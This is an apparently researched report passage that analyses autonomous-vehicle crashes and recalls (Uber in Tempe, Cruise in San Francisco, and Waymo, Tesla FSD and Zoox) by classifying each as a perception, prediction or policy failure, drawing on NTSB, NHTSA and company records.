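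The NTSB's formal probable cause is the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors include Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The findings list the ADS's failure to classify the pedestrian and predict her path, as well as the design that ruled out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable, but the probable cause mentions neither. The NTSB discusses the discarded tracking history only in the body of its report. A researcher who copied only the probable cause into a spreadsheet would therefore record a case of human inattention. The ADS data alone would also be incomplete, because Uber's whole safety plan relied on a person.

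In the Tempe crash, the discarded history, the missing goal and the braking delay were design decisions, and the NTSB reports all three. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on Uber's routes. The unstable classification looks more like a learned blind spot, but the NTSB doesn't explain why the labels kept changing. A shortage of training examples of people pushing bicycles is a natural guess, but whether that was the cause is unknown.

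This evidence is limited because the classifications came only from Uber's system, with no separate record to check them against. Volvo's control modules did separately record the car's speed and movement, and investigators found that those records matched Uber's data.

### San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise crash needs two analyses, one of the first impact and one of the dragging. The main source is a filing by Cruise (2024) with the California Public Utilities Commission. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent as an appendix.

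At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a Nissan with a human driver and a driverless Cruise car set off side by side from a green light. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking, then fled. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car.

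Cruise's perception had worked up to that point. The car had detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked each path only for a conflict with the car's own path. The planning system didn't check whether the two might hit each other, or where the pedestrian might end up if they did. The record supports calling this either a prediction error, because the system didn't forecast the consequences, or a policy error, because it had both paths and didn't slow down.

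The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. By then the Cruise car was classifying her only intermittently, although it still detected something in the space ahead. It began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact and had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her at 18.6 mph.

Cruise wrote in its blog post on the findings that, in the first impact, its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car could have avoided all contact by requesting the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact. A system that responded to the Nissan's collision would have had about two seconds to make that request.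 The redacted pages may explain the discrepancy. Without them, the claim that the impact was unavoidable should be graded "unknown" for the ADS, though it is probably right for a human driver. Exponent estimated that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and then another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop from that speed.

The dragging had different causes. When the car registered an impact, its collision detection system used the latest tracking data to locate it. By then the pedestrian was lying on the road, mostly hidden from the relevant lidar sensors, which could detect only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her at the side of the car, when she was in front of it.

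That mistake determined what the car did next. After a frontal impact with a person, it would have made an emergency stop. After a side impact, it would pull over to the outermost lane, which would normally get a damaged car out of traffic. The car braked to a halt, then set off again less than a tenth of a second later. It travelled about 20 feet with the woman underneath, at up to 7.7 mph.

The car was already in the outermost lane. Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the system did not accept the place where the car had stopped.

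The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, and one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. The car's self-monitoring ordered an immediate and final stop because it treated this mismatch as a malfunction, not because the car had recognised a person. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the system detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

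| Correction | Likely effect on the dragging | Confidence grade |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the impact at the front of the car | Emergency stop, so no dragging | Stated |
| Label the lane edge correctly | Car probably stays where it first stopped | Map error stated; its effect alone is a deduction, since the full stopping criteria are redacted |
| Classify her steadily as a pedestrian | None, because the system treated all non-vehicles as people after a collision | Stated |
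| Recognise her legs under the car | Depends on whether any rule would then have stopped the car | Unknown |
| Stay put after hitting a person, wherever the impact was | No dragging | Inferred from the remedy |

Exponent calls the misread side impact the "root cause" of the dragging and the map error a "contributing factor". But by its own account, correcting either one would probably have kept the car still, so ranking one above the other is more a matter of convention than logic. Exponent also acknowledges that it is "not possible to assign a single root cause" to the incident as a whole.

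The intermittent classification in the third row of the table played no part in the decision to pull over, though it is the most striking perception failure in the trace and a reader might well blame it for everything that followed. The decision depended on where the system located her, and correct classification would not have changed it.

Exponent also found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car had requested a recalibration of its right front camera on the morning of the crash, and technicians finished the work before noon. The remaining explanation is that the system worked as built, but with a map error and a post-collision response suited to a different type of collision. Cruise's prediction model was a deep learning system, but the response appears to have followed prescribed severity levels and manoeuvres. The evidence that training caused the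 dragging is therefore weak.

This source calls for caution because Cruise paid for the analysis and supplied the data, and Exponent noted that it lacked the time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. A commentary by Stanford CIS (2024) also pointed out that the published version is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Findings that count against Cruise, such as the map error, are easier to trust than those that favour it, such as the finding on whether the first impact was avoidable.

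### What Cruise left out

The Standing General Order called for Cruise's written reports to NHTSA to include details before, during and after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that the first report, on October 3, described how the Nissan had thrown the pedestrian into the Cruise car's path but left out the pullover and the dragging. The second, on October 10, repeated that account and added that there were no updates. Only the third, on November 3, mentioned that the car had pulled her forward "rather than remaining stationary". Cruise added that line after pressure from General Motors, its majority owner.

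A reader who applied the procedure to the first report would have found that a human driver was at fault and that the robotaxi had less than a second to react. The reader could reasonably have concluded that the ADS had not failed in any important way, but the sentence missing from the report reverses that conclusion.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. One of its directors had posted a message about it to an internal channel at 3:45 that morning. At the meetings, staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions, without describing the dragging themselves. In the NHTSA meeting, the presenter paused the video at the point of impact and never restarted it. California DMV officials recalled seeing a video that ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who attended recalled playing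 the full version over a bad connection, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer couldn't establish which account was right.

That day, Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. and filed its written report, which left out the dragging, at 2:37 p.m. NHTSA therefore had better evidence than the public, because the public record omitted the dragging for a month. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging had drafted the report. The same paralegal filed the second report without a lawyer's review, after misunderstanding a colleague's reply about the pedestrian's medical condition. California had no written crash narrative to compare with the federal reports, because Cruise concluded that the state's crash form applied only to testing permits and this car was operating under a deployment permit.

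Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and a fixation on correcting news stories that had left out the Nissan. It did not find that the evidence showed an intent to mislead. However, the firm worked for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors but none of the regulators.

On October 16, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing this crash and three other incidents, two of which it knew about only from social media. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. In November, Cruise filed a recall for software that could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing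 report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Later in 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise for the incomplete reports, and the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more forgiving account.

### Systems without separate parts

Both traces exist because the software kept a list of objects, with a label and a predicted path for each. A single end-to-end network may keep no such list, and someone could reasonably object that the procedure then can't be applied. On this view, if the network never classified the pedestrian, there is no fact about whether it misclassified her, and "perception gap" and "policy error" are two descriptions of the same wrong output.

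Logs alone can't show whether perception or policy failed, but the car's behaviour can when someone changes the scene in a controlled way. Popov and colleagues include in their model the possibility that a driving policy fails despite perfect perception, which suggests a test. The tester makes the hazard much easier to detect while leaving the correct action the same. If the car now does the right thing, perception caused the original failure. If it still does the wrong thing, and its behaviour shows that it is responding to the hazard in some way, the policy caused the failure.

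Three changes to the Tempe scene would illustrate this:

- Remove the bicycle and have the woman walk the same path at the same speed. If the car then brakes in time, the trouble was in identifying a person with a bicycle.
- Put the bicycle back and paint a crosswalk under her. If that makes the car brake, the trouble was in its expectations about where people cross, which is a prediction error.
- Remove the crosswalk and start the encounter earlier, so that gentle braking is enough. A car that brakes here but not in the original scene has a problem with hard braking, which is a policy error.

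None of these tests requires looking inside the software. On Uber's actual system, the third test would presumably have exposed the rule that suppressed emergency braking, although the classification failure might have hidden it. That possibility is a reason to run the changes in combination as well as separately.

Two experiments on the Tempe scene come close to this design. Both tested Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the encounter, varying the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle and assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. According to the NTSB, the simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, then drove a real XC90 on a closed track at a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the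 dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The simulation tested the braking decisions without sensor errors, and the track test included the real sensors. If a car succeeded in the simulation but failed on the track, perception would be the likely cause. If it failed in the simulation, better sensing wouldn't have helped. Volvo's system did reasonably well in both, so neither test revealed a serious failure of either type. It was also a conventional driver-assistance system, so these results support the method but don't prove that it works on an end-to-end network. Such a network has nowhere for an engineer to insert perfect perception. The nearest substitute is very clear sensor data, such as data from the same scene in daylight with nothing blocking the view.

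The method can also mislead because a single change can affect more than one thing. Painting a crosswalk, for example, changes both what the cameras record and how the system predicts pedestrians will move, so a careful tester would also paint similar markings where they shouldn't matter. They would need to run each version many times, because random failures can make it look as if a change had an effect when it didn't.

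The hardest case is a car that ignores the hazard in every version. Its behaviour can't show whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her and gave her no weight. Engineers can try to find out by training a probe, a small classifier that looks for pedestrians in the network's internal values. Even if the probe succeeds, the network may not use that information when choosing an action. If it fails, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't read. The objection therefore holds for a car like this, and "unknown" is the right grade unless other tests can distinguish the two explanations.

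These experiments also need the software, or a simulator that runs it, and usually only the company has those. California's power to demand footage of the objects that a car was tracking will be less useful for cars that don't track objects explicitly. To work out which part of the system failed in one of those cars, a regulator would need the company to rerun the event with specified changes and hand over all the results, including the runs in which the car's behavior stayed the same.

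## Objects and hazards the vehicle did not recognise

For most perception failures, the only public evidence is a recall report of a few pages or the opening document of an investigation, much less than is available for Tempe and San Francisco. These records can still help to distinguish sensing limits from recognition failures, which look identical to a bystander. A sensing limit means the sensor data never contained the hazard, because it was hidden, too thin, too low or lost in glare. In a recognition failure, the data contained the hazard but the software ignored it, mislabelled it or underrated it, as Uber's software did when it kept changing its classification of the pedestrian in Tempe. Only a recognition failure can be a learned blind spot. A company has to deal with a sensing limit by adding sensors, slowing its cars down or keeping them away from the hazard.

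### How training can hide an object

A typical learned detector gives each region of a scene a probability for every category its developers chose, such as car, pedestrian or cone, and one for "background". These probabilities add up to 1, so the detector must classify an object outside the list as either a listed category or background. Training often makes background the more likely result. For example, if the people who labelled the training images had no label for a chain across a driveway, they left every chain unmarked, and the detector learned to treat chains as background.

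A detector can fail to recognise rare objects even when they have a label. Training usually minimises the average error over all N examples, L = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the error on example i. If chains appear in 10 examples out of a million, a detector can get every one wrong with almost no effect on L. Engineers can give rare examples more weight, but only for the objects they have thought of.

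One defence is a general obstacle detector, which looks for anything solid in the car's path without identifying it. Lidar suits this well, but it also picks up drifting leaves and plastic bags, and a car that braked hard for all of them would risk rear-end collisions. The system therefore has to estimate which objects are harmless to hit, and Waymo's 2024 recall concerned an estimate of this kind.

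### The pole in the alley

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley, where a passenger was waiting, when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car but hurt nobody. It is the only crash in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles. According to the report, a collision could occur when four things were true together:

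1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The report doesn't define "damage score", but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A system can't score an object it hasn't detected, so the car must have detected the pole, and we can rule out a sensing limit with some confidence.

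Whether this counts as a perception gap is harder to say. Imagine a simple planner that picks the path with the lowest cost, p × d + c, where p is the chance of hitting an object, d is its damage score and c is the inconvenience of the path. Say that stopping short of the pickup point has an inconvenience of 2, and that driving on means certain contact with the pole. If d is 100, the car stops short. If d is 1, driving into the pole is the cheaper option, and the planner has done its arithmetic correctly. (Waymo hasn't published how its planner really uses the score.)

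In this picture the planner had bad information, which points to a perception failure. Waymo's report also places the score in the perception system. The argument for calling it a policy failure is that the car had detected and located the object, and that judging how bad it would be to hit something seems to be part of deciding what to do. How low the score must be before the car will drive through an object is certainly a matter of policy.

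On balance, the case of the wooden pole is a perception gap. The system detected the pole but misidentified it as harmless, when a correct description of the scene would have included a solid obstacle. In the flood recall that NHTSA published in 2026, by contrast, the system had detected water it might not be able to cross, and the car still didn't stop.

Waymo updated the software in every affected car between May 29 and June 3, and by June 6 all of them were using a map that included the previously missing road edges. The Robot Report and The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* both describe the software change as correcting the low damage score for poles, but the recall report mentions only an improved "response" to poles, which could also describe a change in planning.

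The low score and the map error are therefore both "stated". The reason the pole got a low score is "unknown", since Waymo left the cause field empty. The score could have been a learned estimate or a value that an engineer assigned to a category of objects. If it was learned, the training data may explain it. Most poles stand behind a kerb, where the map already keeps cars away, so a bad score for a pole would rarely have affected the driving and engineers would have had little reason to notice it.

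*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a safety engineering blog, suggests that the car would probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and raises the question of how the low score got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Part of the answer is that a test drive past a badly scored pole would have looked normal unless the other three conditions for the crash also held.

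### Gates, chains and barrier arms

Eight days before the pole crash, NHTSA had opened an evaluation of the same generation of Waymo's system. *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, with no injuries. Some cars hit gates, chains or parked vehicles, and others drove in opposing lanes or entered construction zones. *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), which NHTSA sent ten days after opening the evaluation, added nine more reports, including the pole crash. NHTSA wrote that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

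An object that a person can see clearly can still be hard for a particular sensor to detect. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically (an illustrative figure, not Waymo's), they are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and a chain 3 centimetres thick can hang between two of them. At 8 metres the gap is under 3 centimetres, so at least one beam should hit the chain. A car moving at 10 miles per hour can stop in about 3 metres with moderate braking. A sensing limit might therefore explain why a car detected a chain late, but it is a poor excuse for hitting one at parking speed, especially since the car also has cameras.

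Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had identified seven of them, and Waymo told the agency about the other nine. Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded to the detection, but again left the cause field empty.

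The "or" in the gate recall leaves much the same uncertainty as the "and/or" in the freeway construction-zone recall that NHTSA published in 2026. But both alternatives in the gate recall imply that the system detected something. The first would cover a car that detected a chain too late or took it for something harmless, but if Waymo chose its words carefully, neither covers a car that never detected the chain.

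Individual crash reports show that "gates and chains" covers several different failures. Platform Aeronaut, a website that republishes NHTSA's crash data, has three useful ones:

- In August 2024, a car in Scottsdale, Arizona, began to pass a metal gate as it was closing. The car slowed and moved left, but the gate hit its front right sensor (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8357*). The car was responding to the gate, so this looks more like a misjudgement of the gate's movement, or a poor choice of manoeuvre, than a perception gap.
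- In the same city and month, an open gate began to close as a car approached at about 10 miles per hour, and it struck both doors on the passenger side (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8602*). The car may have missed the movement or expected to get through in time.
- In July 2025, a car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park, then crept forward into it at about 2 miles per hour (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11467*). It had evidently detected the arm. Either it lost track of the arm afterwards or it decided that it could go.

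The two Scottsdale crashes may be among Waymo's nine, but the recall report doesn't list each crash. The Los Angeles crash came more than six months after the remedy reached the whole fleet. One crash isn't enough to show that the remedy failed, and Waymo had said only that it "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. It gave no figures. The last collision in the recall report happened on December 11, 2024, while Waymo was still rolling out the update, and the report doesn't say which software version that car was running.

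NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) also raised the possibility of a problem with categories. It treated gates and chains that control traffic as traffic control devices, like signs and signals. A system might correctly recognise a gate as a solid object but not understand that it means "no entry", in which case it would look for a way around the gate when it should turn back. NHTSA asked Waymo for the "failure mechanism(s)" behind each type of behaviour, and for its approach to gated properties and to devices moved after Waymo has mapped an area. An earlier NHTSA letter had asked for video with the predicted and planned paths drawn in. This evidence could help sort the 16 collisions into perception gaps, prediction errors and policy errors, but the recall report contains none of it.

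For these barrier collisions as a group, the fairest grade for the step that failed is "unknown". Their repetition makes a learned blind spot plausible, more so than for the single pole collision, and Waymo had identified these barriers as "an area for improvement" before NHTSA began asking. But a faulty hand-written rule about gates would also produce repeated collisions.

NHTSA closed its 14-month investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing the two recalls, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then the agency had found 367 reports, including 109 of crashes, one of which caused an injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*). Those totals cover every type of behaviour in the investigation, not only collisions with gates.

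### A cat under a car and a pit in the road

Two incidents show how hard the distinction is to draw without an official analysis. In August 2025, one of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. In October, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed a cat that was underneath it. It is unknown what either car detected or what remedy, if any, followed.

Sensors on a car's roof and sides have little or no view of the ground beneath it, so they may be unable to detect a cat that is already there. But some sensor probably had a view of the cat as it approached. A cat 25 centimetres tall would intercept three or four of the illustrative lidar's beams at 20 metres, and more at close range. A car that detected the approaching cat would also need to keep track of it once it was out of view, and wait. The failure could have been in detecting the cat, in keeping track of it or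 in deciding to set off. A detection failure would be more likely if the training set had few small animals or its labels left them out, but there is no public evidence that this was the problem.

A pit is hard to detect for a different reason. General obstacle detectors look for things that stick up, and a pit has nothing above the road surface. For a lidar 2 metres above the road and 20 metres from the edge of a pit 3 metres wide, the line of sight over the near edge drops only 30 centimetres before it reaches the far wall, so the bottom is out of view. The lidar does record a strip where the road surface is missing.

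Wet tarmac can leave similar gaps because it reflects laser pulses away from the sensor. A system that has learned to tolerate gaps on rainy days might also accept a pit. That would be a recognition failure, since the gap appears in the sensor data. This is only one possible explanation for the Chongqing incident. Construction pits usually have barriers or signs around them, and if this one did, the more important question is why the car didn't respond to those. An outsider can't tell without a public crash file like those NHTSA keeps.

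### Glare, fog and dust

The most detailed public material on reduced visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a supervised driver-assistance system rather than a robotaxi. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates in privately owned cars, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA began investigating it in October 2024 after four reports of crashes in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. The agency excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which a car can handle with wipers and headlights.

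FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it also introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating that software. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA document that closed the first phase of the investigation, reports nine crashes by March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA also revealed further crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

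Losing the vehicle ahead may be a sensing limit. If glare saturates a camera, the part of the image that should show the vehicle holds no useful information. But a washed-out image is plain evidence of glare, so software that processes it without concluding that the view is poor has a recognition failure, even if the camera could not have captured the vehicle ahead. The grade for the late or missing alerts is "stated", though NHTSA presents them as concerns in an open investigation. For the lost vehicles, it is "unknown" whether the cause was a sensing limit or a recognition failure.

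The sensing limit also depends on which sensors Tesla chose to install. Radar works in glare and in most fog, so a car with radar might easily detect a vehicle that FSD's cameras cannot. NHTSA has asked for all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's analysis is not public, and its suggestive title alone proves nothing about the nine crashes.

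NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, comes unusually close to asking directly about a learned blind spot. For two versions of the warning software, NHTSA asks for the size of the training, validation and test datasets, the number of examples in each dataset with fog, glare or airborne dust, and ten random examples of every condition that triggers a warning. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system can't recognise.

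NHTSA asks about warning thresholds as well as data, because even a well-trained detector can miss bad conditions. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute out of every 1,000, and the software judges 99% of both good and bad minutes correctly. Over 100,000 minutes, it would catch 99 of the 100 bad ones and raise 999 false alarms. Drivers would hate that many false alarms. The obvious fix is to require stronger evidence before each warning, but then the software would also miss more of the bad minutes. NHTSA has asked what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and what it gave up in return. It has also asked why Tesla changed one alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

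Tesla started work on an update to the warning software on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By the company's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. That leaves six in which even Tesla doesn't suggest it would have helped. The count of nine is probably low, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently. (This refers to how Tesla labels crashes, so it isn't evidence about the labels in its training data.)

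In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and its opening document for that phase adds six recent incidents for review. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and on false detections. The investigation appears to still be open as of early December 2026.

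Its outcome won't apply directly to Tesla's robotaxis, because a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to warn and would have to slow down or stop by itself when its cameras could no longer see well enough. The records so far also don't establish that a shortage of training examples caused the late warnings. That explanation becomes much stronger if Tesla's figures show very few examples of fog and dust. If there are plenty, a more likely cause is the warning threshold, which Tesla's engineers would have set themselves.

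## Movements the vehicle predicted wrongly

When a system detects an object correctly but misjudges where it will be two seconds later, engineers have to change its model of how the object moves. Better sensors or more labelled images won't fix the error, so prediction errors need their own category.

*Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Rao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines motion forecasting as estimating P(Y | X, M), the probability of each future path Y given the road users' motion histories X and a map M. The histories contain positions, velocities and headings (the direction a vehicle faces). Because the forecast is a probability, it can turn out wrong without being a mistake. It is a prediction error only if the evidence available at the time did not support it. If drivers in some situation turn right nine times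 out of ten, a system that gives a right turn a 90% probability is working well, even when a driver does not turn right.

Three recalls identify prediction as the step that failed. That step is therefore graded "stated" in all three, but the reason it failed is harder to establish.

### Cruise and the articulated bus

On March 23, 2023, a two-section articulated bus pulled out of a stop in San Francisco in front of a driverless Cruise car. When the bus slowed down, the car braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph, injuring nobody. Cruise described the damage to its car as minor, while Claims Journal (2023) reported it as moderate.

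The car detected both sections of the bus at first, but then the rear section completely hid the front one. According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the system had recognised that the bus could bend, so it predicted that the rear section would follow the predicted path of the front section, which it could no longer detect. It forecast that the bus would keep moving, but the bus was braking. The part of the bus that the car hit was in view, so a sensing limit can't explain the crash by itself.

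An error like this grows quickly. If a bus brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it is 1 metre behind the position forecast at constant speed after one second, and 9 metres behind after three. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the problem occurred only when a bus slowed close to the car within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view. Presumably the system stopped relying on the hidden section after those few seconds.

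Oddly, a cruder system might have done better. If the software had treated the bus as one rigid box, it would have had only the rear section's actual speed to go on. A shortage of data on articulated vehicles is therefore a poor explanation for this crash, although the shortage is real. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Hitch*, report that few driving datasets focus on heavy trucks, and that the first public one treats truck and trailer as a single rigid body. (They are concerned with the cameras a truck carries, so their work bears only indirectly on how robotaxis model other traffic.)

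Cruise introduced the faulty part of its software in a release on January 12, 2023. That suggests a regression, though the recall report doesn't show that earlier versions would have handled the same manoeuvre correctly. Cruise updated all 300 affected systems on March 25, two days after the crash, but didn't publish what it had changed. A 2025 change to Waymo's prediction software also affected how its cars behaved at school buses.

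### Waymo and the towed pickup

On December 11, 2023, two empty Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was driving straight along a centre turn lane, pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. Part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right, where the Waymo cars were coming up from behind. The front left of each car touched it. Nobody was hurt, and the tow truck's driver didn't stop after the first contact.

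Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) lists the first car as heading south at 35 mph. Its *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2023) lists the second as heading east at 23 mph two minutes later, so the tow truck had evidently turned onto another street. NHTSA's data gives the two crashes different incident IDs, and only the narratives and the recall report connect them.

The geometry of the southbound crash shows how a forecast could go wrong. The tow truck is driving due south and pulling the pickup by its tail, so the pickup's nose points back towards the Waymo car. The nose has also swung west into the car's lane. The real angle isn't public, but suppose the pickup's body is 20 degrees off the line of the road.

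- The pickup faces north, turned 20 degrees towards the west.
- It travels due south.
- If it rolled along its own length, as vehicles normally do, it would travel south, turned 20 degrees towards the east.

If the pickup had been moving along its own length, it would have left the Waymo car's lane. At 35 mph, it would have shifted about 5 metres sideways every second, more than the width of a lane. A model based on heading would therefore have predicted that the lane was about to clear. The prediction would have been the same whether the system took the pickup to be reversing or mistook its tail for its front, because the line of travel is the same in both cases. But the pickup stayed partly in the lane, so each new forecast would have repeated the mistake.

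NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the angle persisted because the rearmost axle of the towed vehicle "had a significant steer angle applied". The pickup was facing backwards, so this was its front axle, and its front wheels were turned. When a tow truck pulls such a vehicle in a straight line, the wheels on the ground roll in the direction of travel, and the body settles at an angle equal to the steering angle.

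*TPK* (2025) describes the "bicycle model" as a common simplification. It merges the two wheels on each axle into one and ties the vehicle's movement to its heading. The middle of the rear axle moves at dx/dt = v cos θ and dy/dt = v sin θ, where v is speed and θ is heading. This works well because the rear wheels of most vehicles don't steer and tyres rarely slide sideways. The pickup's rear wheels were presumably off the ground, so this reasoning probably didn't apply to it.

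Engineers can also build such a rule into a learned predictor. *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) proposes adding a layer that guarantees predicted paths are physically feasible. A network with that guarantee could not predict that a truck would move in a straight line while pointed 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, no matter how many examples of that motion engineers trained it on.

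It is unknown whether Waymo used a model of this kind, but *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which is consistent with such a model. The simplest forecast, that the pickup would keep moving as it had been, would have been correct.

Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between December 20, 2023 and January 12, 2024. It decided to file the recall in February, after five discussions with NHTSA. Here too, the recall report mentions new software but doesn't describe what changed.

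### Zoox and the car that stopped

On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was driving east in the right-hand lane of a Las Vegas street. A car came out from the right, apparently to turn left across the road. The Zoox system predicted that the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right to pass behind it. Instead, the driver stopped in the shoulder lane to give way. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the front left of the car.

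In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox attributed the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction". Predicting that the car would proceed may have been reasonable, and the error was in how strongly the system relied on it. Suppose a collision costs 100 and braking hard in a straight line costs 10, because of the risk from behind. If the system puts the chance that the car will stop at 2%, swerving has an expected cost of 2 and is the better choice. If drivers who creep forward like this actually stop 30% of the time, the real expected cost is 30. The planner would have compared its options correctly using a bad number. (These figures are invented, and Zoox hasn't published its own.)

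The problem occurred only above 40 mph, according to Zoox's simulations and analysis. The recall report doesn't explain why, but stopping distance may be part of the reason. At a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 32 metres to stop from 40 mph and about 12 metres from 25 mph. A faster car has to start braking earlier, when there is less evidence about what the other driver will do.

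Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles after the crash. On April 10 it restarted them in areas where they would stay below 40 mph, and on April 16 and 17 it updated the software. The recall covers 270 vehicles, including test cars with safety drivers. Zoox filled in the cause field, which Cruise and Waymo left empty, but the entry mostly repeats the description of the defect.

The records differ on some details. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) lists the robotaxi's speed as 11 mph, probably because it had already braked. It also includes the other driver's later claim of neck, back and wrist pain, but its severity field still reads "No Injuries Reported".

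A more important conflict is over how the other car was moving. A Zoox statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash* described it as "quickly approaching", while the recall report describes a vehicle that "incrementally encroaches" on the lane. A confident forecast is much easier to defend if the other car was moving fast than if it was creeping. The recall report defines a general class of situations, so it may not match this crash exactly. Outsiders can't tell how unreasonable the forecast was without the robotaxi's data.

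### Assumptions that nearly always hold

Each of the three forecasts depended on something that is true of most traffic.

| Recall | Assumption behind the forecast | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | A bus pulling into traffic keeps moving, and its rear follows its front | The front is hidden and the bus brakes |
| Waymo, 2024 | A vehicle moves along the line it faces (inferred) | A tow truck pulls a vehicle whose wheels are turned |
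| Zoox, 2025 | A car that edges towards a lane will enter it | A driver creeps forward, then gives way |

An earlier Cruise recall has the same pattern. In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when a car approached in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the system predicted that the car would turn right into its path, so it braked hard partway through its turn. The other car went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear. Police put most of the blame on the other driver, who was doing about 40 mph where the limit was 25. But that speed was also evidence against the prediction, because the driver would have had to slow down a lot before turning. Taking a corner with a radius of 15 metres at 40 mph needs more than 2 g of sideways grip, about twice what ordinary tyres provide.

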